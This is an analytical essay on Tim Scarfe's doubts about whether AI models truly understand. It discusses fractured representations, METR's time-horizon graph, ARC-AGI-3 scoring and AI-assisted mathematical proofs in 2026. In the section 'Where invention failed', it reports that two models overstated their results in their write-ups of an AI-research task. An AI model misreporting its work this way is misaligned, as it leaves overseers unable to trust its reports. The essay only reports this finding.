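Some evidence suggests that language models have the same problem. Kumar and colleagues asked GPT-3 to total three pencils, two pens and four erasers, and it answered nine in all three trials. When they asked it to total three chickens, two ducks and four geese, it wrongly answered ten in all three trials. In April 2025, GPT-4o could replace chosen numbers in a list but not chosen words in a sentence. It could draw an extra thumb on a man's hand but not on an ape's.

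These are only a few trials, and people's abilities interfere with each other too. For example, most people are slower to name the colour of a word's ink when the word names another colour.

Other researchers have looked inside models and found that Anthropic's Claude added 36 and 59 partly with a rough rule for adding numbers near 40 and 50. A network trained on moves in the board game Othello used many rules for specific positions instead of the few general rules a human would learn. These findings are closer to what the theory predicts, but a person adding 36 and 59 might also begin with "about 95". Using rough rules doesn't prove a lack of understanding unless the rules fail where a general method would work.

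GPT-4 gets the chickens right, and Kumar and colleagues offer two possible explanations. More training examples may have covered the gap while leaving the separate procedures in place, or the procedures may have merged into one. The merging could happen through "grokking", in which a network that has memorised its examples later switches to a general method. They say nobody yet knows which explanation is right.

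This makes the theory hard to refute from behaviour alone. An odd mistake counts as a sign of fracture, but the fracture may remain even if a later model stops making that mistake. The theory does predict that fractures will do the most damage where training data are sparse, particularly in new research, because little has been written about a new idea.

That is the paper's main argument against relying on scale, because more data mostly improves coverage of subjects people have already written a lot about. Proponents of scaling reply that general procedures learned on familiar subjects can carry over to unfamiliar ones. For example, a model with a single good procedure for addition can use it in an unpublished physics theory.

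### Unknown unknowns instead of AGI

Budd and Scarfe propose to "forget about 'AGI'", because people can't agree on what it means, whether it would be good, or whether it will ever exist. They ask instead for systems that can handle "unknown unknowns", meaning situations that nobody anticipated. This goal is clearer about what users need, but it is difficult to test, because anyone who writes a test situation has already anticipated it. An examiner can keep the test secret from developers, but one good result is still weak evidence that a system will handle the next surprise. The proposal therefore still lacks a pass mark, as Scarfe's earlier position did.

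Budd and Scarfe also criticise Chollet's measure of intelligence for ignoring what happens inside a system, which Chollet left out on purpose. They think this allows a system to score well without "anything we would recognise as understanding". This seems too strong as a criticism of his definition, because in principle his measure already penalises bad structure when it slows learning. Chollet divides skill by prior knowledge and experience, so system B, which needs extra examples for the negative side of its graph, would score lower than A.

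The criticism works better against scores on Chollet's puzzles. Melanie Mitchell's team gave o3 and three other reasoning models simple ARC-like puzzles and asked them to state the rules. According to Budd and Scarfe, the models solved up to 77.7% of the puzzles, against 73% for people, but their correct answers relied on unintended rules more often than people's did. A model that uses an unintended rule can solve one puzzle and fail on the next. The authors add that newer models might do better.

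Instead of Chollet's measure, they emphasise creativity, which they think a system needs in unfamiliar territory. They say a creative idea extends a "phylogeny", the line of earlier ideas it builds on, much as the skull built on symmetry. A forger who paints a perfect Mona Lisa may be hopeless at a new portrait, having understood only the paint on the canvas. The creator doesn't need to intend the result, though. They give the example of Percy Spencer, who invented the microwave oven after noticing that radar equipment had melted the chocolate bar in his pocket.

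They borrow a scale of creativity from the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden. The lowest level is recombining existing ideas, the next is exploring the possibilities of a domain, and the highest is changing the domain itself. They place language models at the lowest level and AlphaGo at the middle one. They write that AlphaGo's move 37 in its second game against Lee Sedol was "an authentic creative discovery".

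### Are language models derivative?

The word "interpolated" in the article's title recalls the argument LeCun attacked on Scarfe's show in 2022. Budd and Scarfe use the word loosely to mean recombining patterns from the training data. This usage isn't affected by LeCun's point about geometry, but it means they need other evidence.

Some of it comes from the way developers train the models. A model that did perfectly on its training objective would reproduce its training text, so Budd and Scarfe conclude that any novelty is an accidental failure to copy. But these failures aren't random, because a model too small to store all its text has to learn regularities in order to predict it, and those regularities also apply to sentences that nobody has written. Similarly, a simple physical law fitted to noisy measurements misses most of the data points, and nobody considers that a flaw in the law.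 Budd and Scarfe themselves quote Kambhampati's remark that compression brings some generalisation, though they count the result as recombination.

They also cite the Creativity Index, which gives a text a higher score the harder it is to rebuild from snippets of other texts. Professional writers and historical figures scored consistently higher than ChatGPT, GPT-4 and LLaMA 2, and training the models on human feedback lowered their scores. This is decent evidence that the models' wording is stale. It is much weaker evidence about their ideas, since an original proof in standard mathematical prose would score badly and random words would score very well.

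Other tests they report, on models that were old by January 2026, are less favourable to their case. GPT-4 beat people at three tasks that require unusual ideas, such as new uses for a common object. On a test of practical improvisation, such as warming a pizza with hotel-room equipment, people beat all seven models tried, but GPT-4 came close.

The article's section on reasoning models discusses the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, where models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard by solving five of the six problems. Budd and Scarfe share the view of Greg Burnham of Epoch AI that those five were comparatively easy and only the sixth needed creativity. The section also covers an OpenAI researcher's announcement that GPT-5-pro had improved a theorem in an optimisation paper. Budd found the model's proof competent but standard. The paper's second version, which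 was already online, had a stronger result and, in his view, a more creative proof. The article also quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, who said that such models had so far taught mathematicians nothing profound.

Their explanation of these limits leaves out part of how reasoning models are trained. They describe a reasoning model as a language model tuned to produce chains of thought like those in its training data, and they cite research in which tuning on incorrect chains still improved performance. That research is a good reason not to take a model's chain of thought at face value. But training also rewards correct answers, which can reinforce a method that appears nowhere in the training text.

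AlphaZero makes the gap more serious. Budd and Scarfe say it created its own phylogeny by playing millions of games against itself. Yet its developers trained its network by gradient descent towards one fixed goal, winning, the kind of training Kumar and colleagues expect to cause fractures. If AlphaZero could build a useful history of ideas that way, a reasoning model might build one from its own attempts at proofs, and nothing in the article rules this out. Budd and Scarfe concede that reasoning models "technically synthesise new programs on-the-fly". They object that the models do so inefficiently and shallowly, but this is a difference of degree, which further progress could shrink.

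### Human supervision and the later version

For now, Budd and Scarfe prefer that people and AI work together. They also favour systems in which a language model proposes solutions and something else checks them. One example is Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which found a way to multiply four-by-four matrices in 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969 needs.

They argue that the checker can supply understanding that the model lacks, but this doesn't fit all their examples. In Jeremy Berman's system for ARC-AGI-2, the only checker that wasn't itself a language model compared finished grids with the known answers. Such a check can reject bad ideas, but the good ones have to come from the language models.

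Skilled users also act as checkers by writing precise prompts and rejecting bad output. Budd and Scarfe call crediting the AI with these users' contribution the "supervisor illusion". When Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that top engineers now delegate almost all their coding to AI, Budd and Scarfe replied that this works because they are top engineers. Weaker programmers who try to work as fast accumulate "understanding debt", code that they can't repair because they never understood it.

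This part of the argument could be tested by giving experts and novices the same series of models. If the gap between their results shrank with each new model, the expert's contribution would be getting less important. The article also lists test suites and type systems among the things that keep a model on track. These catch errors automatically, so a model's need for constraints doesn't show that it needs a human supervisor.

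The evidence from chess and Go is mixed for the same reason. Go players became more accurate and more creative after they began to study with strong programs. But the programs beat the best humans without help from a human partner.

The authors leave open the possibility that AI could be creative. They suggest that future systems might gain the missing understanding by interacting with the physical world, and write that greatness perhaps can't be fully automated, "at least not yet".

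The later version, *Why Creativity Cannot Be Interpolated*, gives a more definite condition. Its abstract, which atomless (2026) posted on the arts site CreativeApplications.Net in June, divides constraints into three levels. Physical constraints are built into matter, and concrete constraints are present in one fixed system. At the third level, a system models the constraint and can consider what would happen if the constraint were different. The abstract connects understanding with this third level, and says that language models are coherent within a single frame but have no "trajectory of their own".

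They still consider human-AI work the most promising path, but don't rule out "any system—biological or artificial" that learns well-factored representations and uses them to extend its own line of ideas. A machine could then qualify without a body or a human partner. Researchers could look for such representations inside a model, though the abstract gives no threshold for how well-factored they must be.

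### Dates

Scarfe's guests were more willing to give dates. In June 2025 he hosted a debate between former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, and Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks. Machine Learning Street Talk's *Three Red Lines We're About to Cross Toward AGI* (2025) lists Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI as 2028. Marcus objected that problems of cognition he had described in 2001 were still unsolved.

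Machine Learning Street Talk's December 2025 episode with the sports scientist Mike Israetel, *I Desperately Want To Live In The Matrix*, has a segment on when superintelligence will arrive. No forecast by Scarfe from either episode has been found.

The closest he came was a comment on a forecast by Amodei, who had suggested that AI could displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. Budd and Scarfe answered that extrapolating from expert users to the whole market was "likely to disappoint". That is a doubt about how fast AI will change the economy, and a person could share it while expecting AGI before 2030.

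## 2026: time horizons, ARC-AGI-3 and mathematical discovery

Many arguments for short timelines rely on one graph from METR, a research group that tests what AI models can do. On 4 May 2026, Scarfe questioned METR's founder, Beth Barnes, and her colleague David Rein about it in Machine Learning Street Talk's *The AI Models Smart Enough to Know They're Cheating*. He told them that Daniel Kokotajlo considered their work probably the single most important piece of evidence on timelines.

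### How METR measures a time horizon

The graph tracks each model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes in half of its attempts. AXRP's *47* (2026), an interview with Rein, gives the example of Claude Opus 4.5, which had a horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes. This is the time a skilled person would need, not the time the model takes.

METR had 228 tasks by May. In a very short one, the model must find the file that contains a security key. In a medium one, it must compute basic statistics from a data file, which takes a data scientist 5 to 15 minutes. One of the longest is to train a language model without using division or exponentiation. METR recruits people with relevant experience who haven't seen the task, and times them in nearly the same computer environment that the models use. It has measured times for about two-thirds of the tasks and estimated the rest.

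The models then attempt every task several times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person takes to do the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model has a 50% chance of success. If β were 1, a model with Opus 4.5's horizon would succeed on 80% of tasks that take a person 73 minutes and 20% of tasks that take 19 hours.

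Scarfe asked why the headline figure uses a 50% success rate, since an employer would want 80% or 90%. According to The Transcript Desk's *The AI Progress Chart Everyone Is Misreading*, an edited transcript of the episode, Barnes answered that a model usually either succeeds at a given task every time or fails every time. A 50% horizon therefore means the model can do about half the tasks of that length, and a user can learn which half. This is a good answer for repeated work but less helpful to someone delegating a new kind of job.

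The time-horizon estimates are rough. Even qualified people can differ by a factor of three in how long they take on a task, and Barnes put the error bars for the latest model at about a factor of two in each direction. METR reported in November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, an error of a factor of two shifts a forecast by only about 3.6 months.

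The same report gives horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. A working month is about 167 hours, 2.6 doublings away, so the trend would reach it in about nine and a half months. In May Scarfe had cited the popular claim of a doubling every seven months, and doubted whether anyone could legitimately talk about month-long tasks when people had timed nothing longer than about 30 hours. The projection to a month is still extrapolation, but the trend has not weakened since he objected.

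### Do the tasks measure the right thing?

Scarfe's larger worry was construct validity, or whether a test measures the ability people take it to measure. He borrowed a list of problems from Melanie Mitchell: test questions can leak into the training data, a model can adapt answers to similar questions, and it can reach a right answer by a shortcut that fails elsewhere.

Barnes replied that METR worries less about whether a model works "the right way". She argued that if the tasks are varied, realistic and absent from the training data, a model that completes them must have whatever abilities they require. She distrusts benchmarks built around a theory of what models lack, because developers tend to overfit to them. But the METR researchers conceded that the training data resembled their tasks more than either resembled a random sample of valuable work. Rein added that a 12-hour task in someone's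 own job might take an outside contractor weeks, because the contractor lacks the background.

Scarfe then offered a broader theory of contamination. Programmers who use Claude work out what their software should do and type it in, and he believes Anthropic absorbs this information. Common jobs then become "automation problems", while users still have to do the thinking for unusual ones. He asked whether this could explain all of the acceleration.

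Absorbing other people's specifications could explain some of the models' progress. But Rein said models were also improving on messier tasks, where METR gives a couple of sentences and leaves the model to decide what to build. Models do worse on these than on well-specified tasks but have improved at a roughly similar rate. If they were mainly absorbing specifications, progress on vague, one-off tasks should be slower. Rein warned that his evidence was less systematic than the main graph, though METR also reported progress on hard-to-score tasks in November.

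Scarfe summed up his position by saying that "LLMs do more with more", whereas intelligence means doing more with less. His example was the leaked source code of Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, which a friend of his had found badly organised. Rein compared such code to the output of early compilers, which wasted memory but still transformed programming. Barnes suggested judging code by whether anyone can build a larger working system on top of it. Some evidence supported Scarfe. Even when AI-written changes had passed the automatic tests, project maintainers accepted them at only about half the rate of human ones.

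Towards the end, Scarfe defined intelligence as the ability to acquire abilities and said he wasn't worried, because "I don't think today's models are truly intelligent at all". Barnes agreed with much of the premise. She thought models were far worse than people at generalising and at learning from a few examples, but so fast and cheap that they could partly compensate, for instance by rewriting a badly designed program from scratch. She put the chance of AI improving itself autonomously during 2026 at a low single-digit percentage.

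The two mostly agreed about learning efficiency but disagreed about how much it matters. Scarfe then made his conclusion harder to defend by adding that intelligence is overrated and that knowledge is the crux. If knowledge matters more, a very knowledgeable system could change the world without being intelligent in his sense. He answered that a language model is like a library, which contains everyone's perspective but has none of its own, so it needs experts to direct it. But that is a claim about what models can do unaided, and METR's tasks at least partly test that.

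### ARC-AGI-3: games without instructions

On 1 July Scarfe's show, Machine Learning Street Talk, released an interview with the Tufa Labs team competing on ARC-AGI-3. The show discloses in the episode's notes that Tufa Labs is a sponsor.

The first two versions of ARC-AGI gave the solver worked examples. ARC-AGI-3 instead consists of small video games with no instructions, 135 of them according to Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI*. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and has to work out by experimenting what the controls do and what counts as winning. A mouse click can land on any of 4,096 cells, and a game can take hundreds of actions, so the player cannot feasibly try every sequence.

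An early preview was less secure. Dries Smit of Tufa Labs won it with a program that learned which actions changed the picture and kept trying those, with no notion of a goal. The organisers then made the games harder and started to score efficiency. As the team explains in Machine Learning Street Talk's *The Benchmark With No Instructions* (2026), the score for a completed level is

(human baseline actions / AI actions)²

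If the human baseline is 20 actions, an AI that takes 40 scores 25%, and one that takes 60 scores 11%. An agent that finishes every level with twice the human number of actions gets the same total as one that matches people on a quarter of the levels and fails the rest. A low score can therefore mean either that a model doesn't understand the games or that it understands them slowly.

Official ARC-AGI-3 scores were very low in mid-2026. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) put Claude Opus 4.8 in the lead on 1 June with 1.5%, at a cost of about $10,000. Developers have released much stronger models since, so this score should not be read as a limit on what AI models can do.

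The Tufa team said models could score 35% or 36% on the public games with a harness, which is software that lets the model run code and gives it general advice on approaching a game. They estimated that these systems finished between half and two-thirds of the public games but wasted actions. The harness may not explain the whole gap between 1.5% and 36%, because the organisers describe the private games as harder.

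People disagree about whether a harness should count. Greg Kamradt, the president of ARC Prize, told Push to Talk that official tests leave out special harnesses because he wants to see when the models themselves get more intelligent. Scarfe leaned the same way, saying he can guide even GPT-3.5 to the answer if he already knows how to solve the problem. His guests replied that their guidance applied to games in general, and that people bring similar habits from a lifetime of play. One of them had shown a game to a professional video-game player, who finished the first level in three seconds without a wasted move.

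This would be easier to judge if someone ran the same harness on private games its designers had never seen. There is already some evidence against Scarfe's view that harnesses work by building the constraints of a domain into the system. ARC Prize reports that Tufa Labs won a milestone prize with a light harness around a small open model. The team found that hand-made tools made the model worse, and credited its gains to better base models and to letting the model see images.

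### Performance without competence

In the July interview, Scarfe apparently granted that reasoning models are intelligent in the sense that they adapt, which is more than he had allowed in May. But he objected that they stitch together fractured representations and so get "the right answer but for the wrong reasons". The show's notes call this "performance, not competence". He argued that people take a more valid path and acquire reusable abstractions.

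Some of the failures in the games fit his description. Agents often decided the goal was to run down their energy bar, and they rarely dropped a wrong idea once they had settled on it. In one game, an agent lined everything up correctly but didn't take the last step to the exit because the exit seemed to be outside the maze. Kamradt has seen models mistake a new game for Battleships or Pac-Man.

But the team also found that changing the colours and rotating the picture made games harder for people as well as for models. People evidently rely on familiar associations, such as that a bright object is worth touching. Smit suggested that human minds are overfitted to the world they evolved in, which might be why quantum physics is so unintuitive. Scarfe partly agreed, saying that if people's orderly, symbolic reasoning is a story they tell afterwards rather than the real cause of their thinking,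 maybe AI doesn't need it either.

Scarfe conceded more on planning. He first said that language models can't plan because a transformer, the kind of network they use, can't run a planning algorithm. His guests pointed out that a model can write a search program in Python and run it. Scarfe agreed, saying, "I hadn't quite incorporated that." The guests added that agents also plan how to discover the rules, which no ready-made search program does for them.

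Scarfe also thought it "almost unfair" to penalise wasted actions on a first attempt. He would let an agent solve a game "the dumb way", compress what it had learned into reusable knowledge, and then see if it did better on the next game. This proposal is useful because the official score can rank an agent that learns between games below one that doesn't. Suppose three games share the same rules and people need 20 actions for each. An agent that takes 200, then 60, then 20 actions averages 37%, while one that takes 30 every time averages 44%.

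The Tufa team replied that the penalty is a practical way to stop brute force, and that people in the ARC community had discussed repeat attempts as an idea for a fourth version. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* presents the current score as the series' first formal measure of learning efficiency. The score counts the experience an agent uses during a game but leaves out prior knowledge, including any practice on similar games.

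### The proofs of autumn 2026

By the end of November 2026, Kevin Buzzard's remark that AI had taught mathematicians nothing profound was out of date, and Budd and Scarfe's claim that language models only recombine ideas was harder to defend.

On 8 September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) notes that OpenAI wrote its result in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Hours before the announcement, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had described progress that he and Levent Alpöge had made on the problem, building on a programme that two other mathematicians had started. The timing suggests that human work had made at least one approach to the problem feasible.

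The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture that OpenAI released on 6 October is harder to describe as recombination. The conjecture concerns problems in which finding the best answer is too slow, so programmers settle for a good approximation. For instance, a known method splits a network into two groups so that the number of links between them is at least 87.8% of the maximum. The conjecture implies that guaranteeing any higher percentage is NP-hard, meaning a fast way to do so would also give fast methods for a huge range of other hard problems. In *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), Scott Aaronson reports that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction.

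Every step of the proof follows from known axioms by known rules, as in every human proof, so calling it recombination for that reason would not distinguish models from mathematicians. If recombination means reassembling ideas that experts would recognise, Moshkovitz's judgement is strong evidence that the proof is something else.

Anthropic's 3-SAT algorithm tests a different part of Budd and Scarfe's argument, the "supervisor illusion" about who deserves the credit. The 3-SAT problem is to decide whether n true-or-false variables can be set to meet a list of conditions, each involving three variables. Checking every assignment takes 2^n steps, and the Exponential Time Hypothesis was that no method could avoid this exponential growth. In the new algorithm, the exponent grows more slowly than n. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026), an internal Claude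 model found the core of the algorithm on 16 October with no human input.

People had built the model and posed the problem, but nobody steered it towards this solution. The result also contradicted the many papers that had assumed the hypothesis was true. A system that only repeated the prevailing view in its training text would have been unlikely to refute that view. OpenAI's AI also refuted the hypothesis.

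The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, better fits Budd and Scarfe's preferred picture of people and AI working together. Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, found the proof with Claude and released it on 20 November. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), quotes him as saying that he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Alpöge's expert guidance mattered, but he was not supplying all the understanding by the end.

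The proof is also relevant to an argument Scarfe had made in May. He doubted that an AI could do a task too complex for people to specify in advance, and gave four months of work as an example. Barnes thought this was obviously too strong. The Riemann hypothesis takes one sentence to state, and mathematicians had failed to prove it for 167 years, so a long task can have a short specification. Scarfe's point is stronger for software, where clients often discover what they want only after using a first version. He said he often jokes that the true mark of AGI will be building something like the Linux operating system, which is the closest he has come to saying what would count as AGI.

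The first version of the Riemann proof had 17 million lines of Lean, which looks like doing "more with more". A version with 76,000 lines appeared five days later. Scarfe wants agents in ARC-AGI-3 to find a clumsy solution first and then compress it, and if Claude did most of the shortening, it did something close to that.

### Where invention failed

Epoch AI got much weaker results when it asked models to invent a training method for AI. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), it compared their methods with a recent human one that the models had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they had already been exposed to the human method, which is the kind of contamination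 that Scarfe worries about.

These models did not produce the proofs, so differences between models may also contribute to the contrast between mathematics and AI research. The difference between the tasks probably matters too. Lean can immediately check whether a step in a proof is valid, while experiments on training methods are slow and noisy, and researchers have to judge whether a small gain is real. The test supports a narrower version of Scarfe's doubt, that models invent much less reliably when their ideas can't be checked quickly and easily.

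Neither the proofs nor Epoch AI's test measures learning efficiency. Lean would accept the same proof whether the system had practised on a hundred problems or a billion. Epoch AI controlled for one piece of prior knowledge by choosing a method the first two models hadn't seen, but it scored the quality of their inventions rather than how much experience they needed. METR's horizons are also based on which tasks a model can finish, not on what it took to learn them. A more direct test would use a field of mathematics devised after a model's training and count how many worked examples the model and a group of graduate students each needed to solve new problems in it.

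Scarfe may therefore still be right that models learn inefficiently, but the inefficiency didn't prevent these discoveries.

### Scarfe's autumn episodes

Scarfe's show, Machine Learning Street Talk, lists an 8 September episode with Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen about their report *AI 2040: Plan A*. Kokotajlo's timelines are still short. According to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of his interview on another podcast, his median estimate for the full automation of AI research is the end of 2028.

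On 21 September the show released "Why Scaling Prediction Cannot Create Intelligence", with Alexander Mattick. A later episode with Leo de Moura, who created Lean, covered proofs that no human can read. Another, with Kevin Hartnett, who wrote a book about Lean, came out on 26 October under the title "Mathematics Just Changed Forever". These titles don't show what Scarfe himself thinks, or whether the proofs have changed his mind about scaling.

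Scarfe gave no date for AGI in the METR or Tufa Labs interviews. He came closest in July, during a discussion of whether scale alone would eventually beat ARC-AGI-3, when he said there was too much uncertainty to rule that out within two years.
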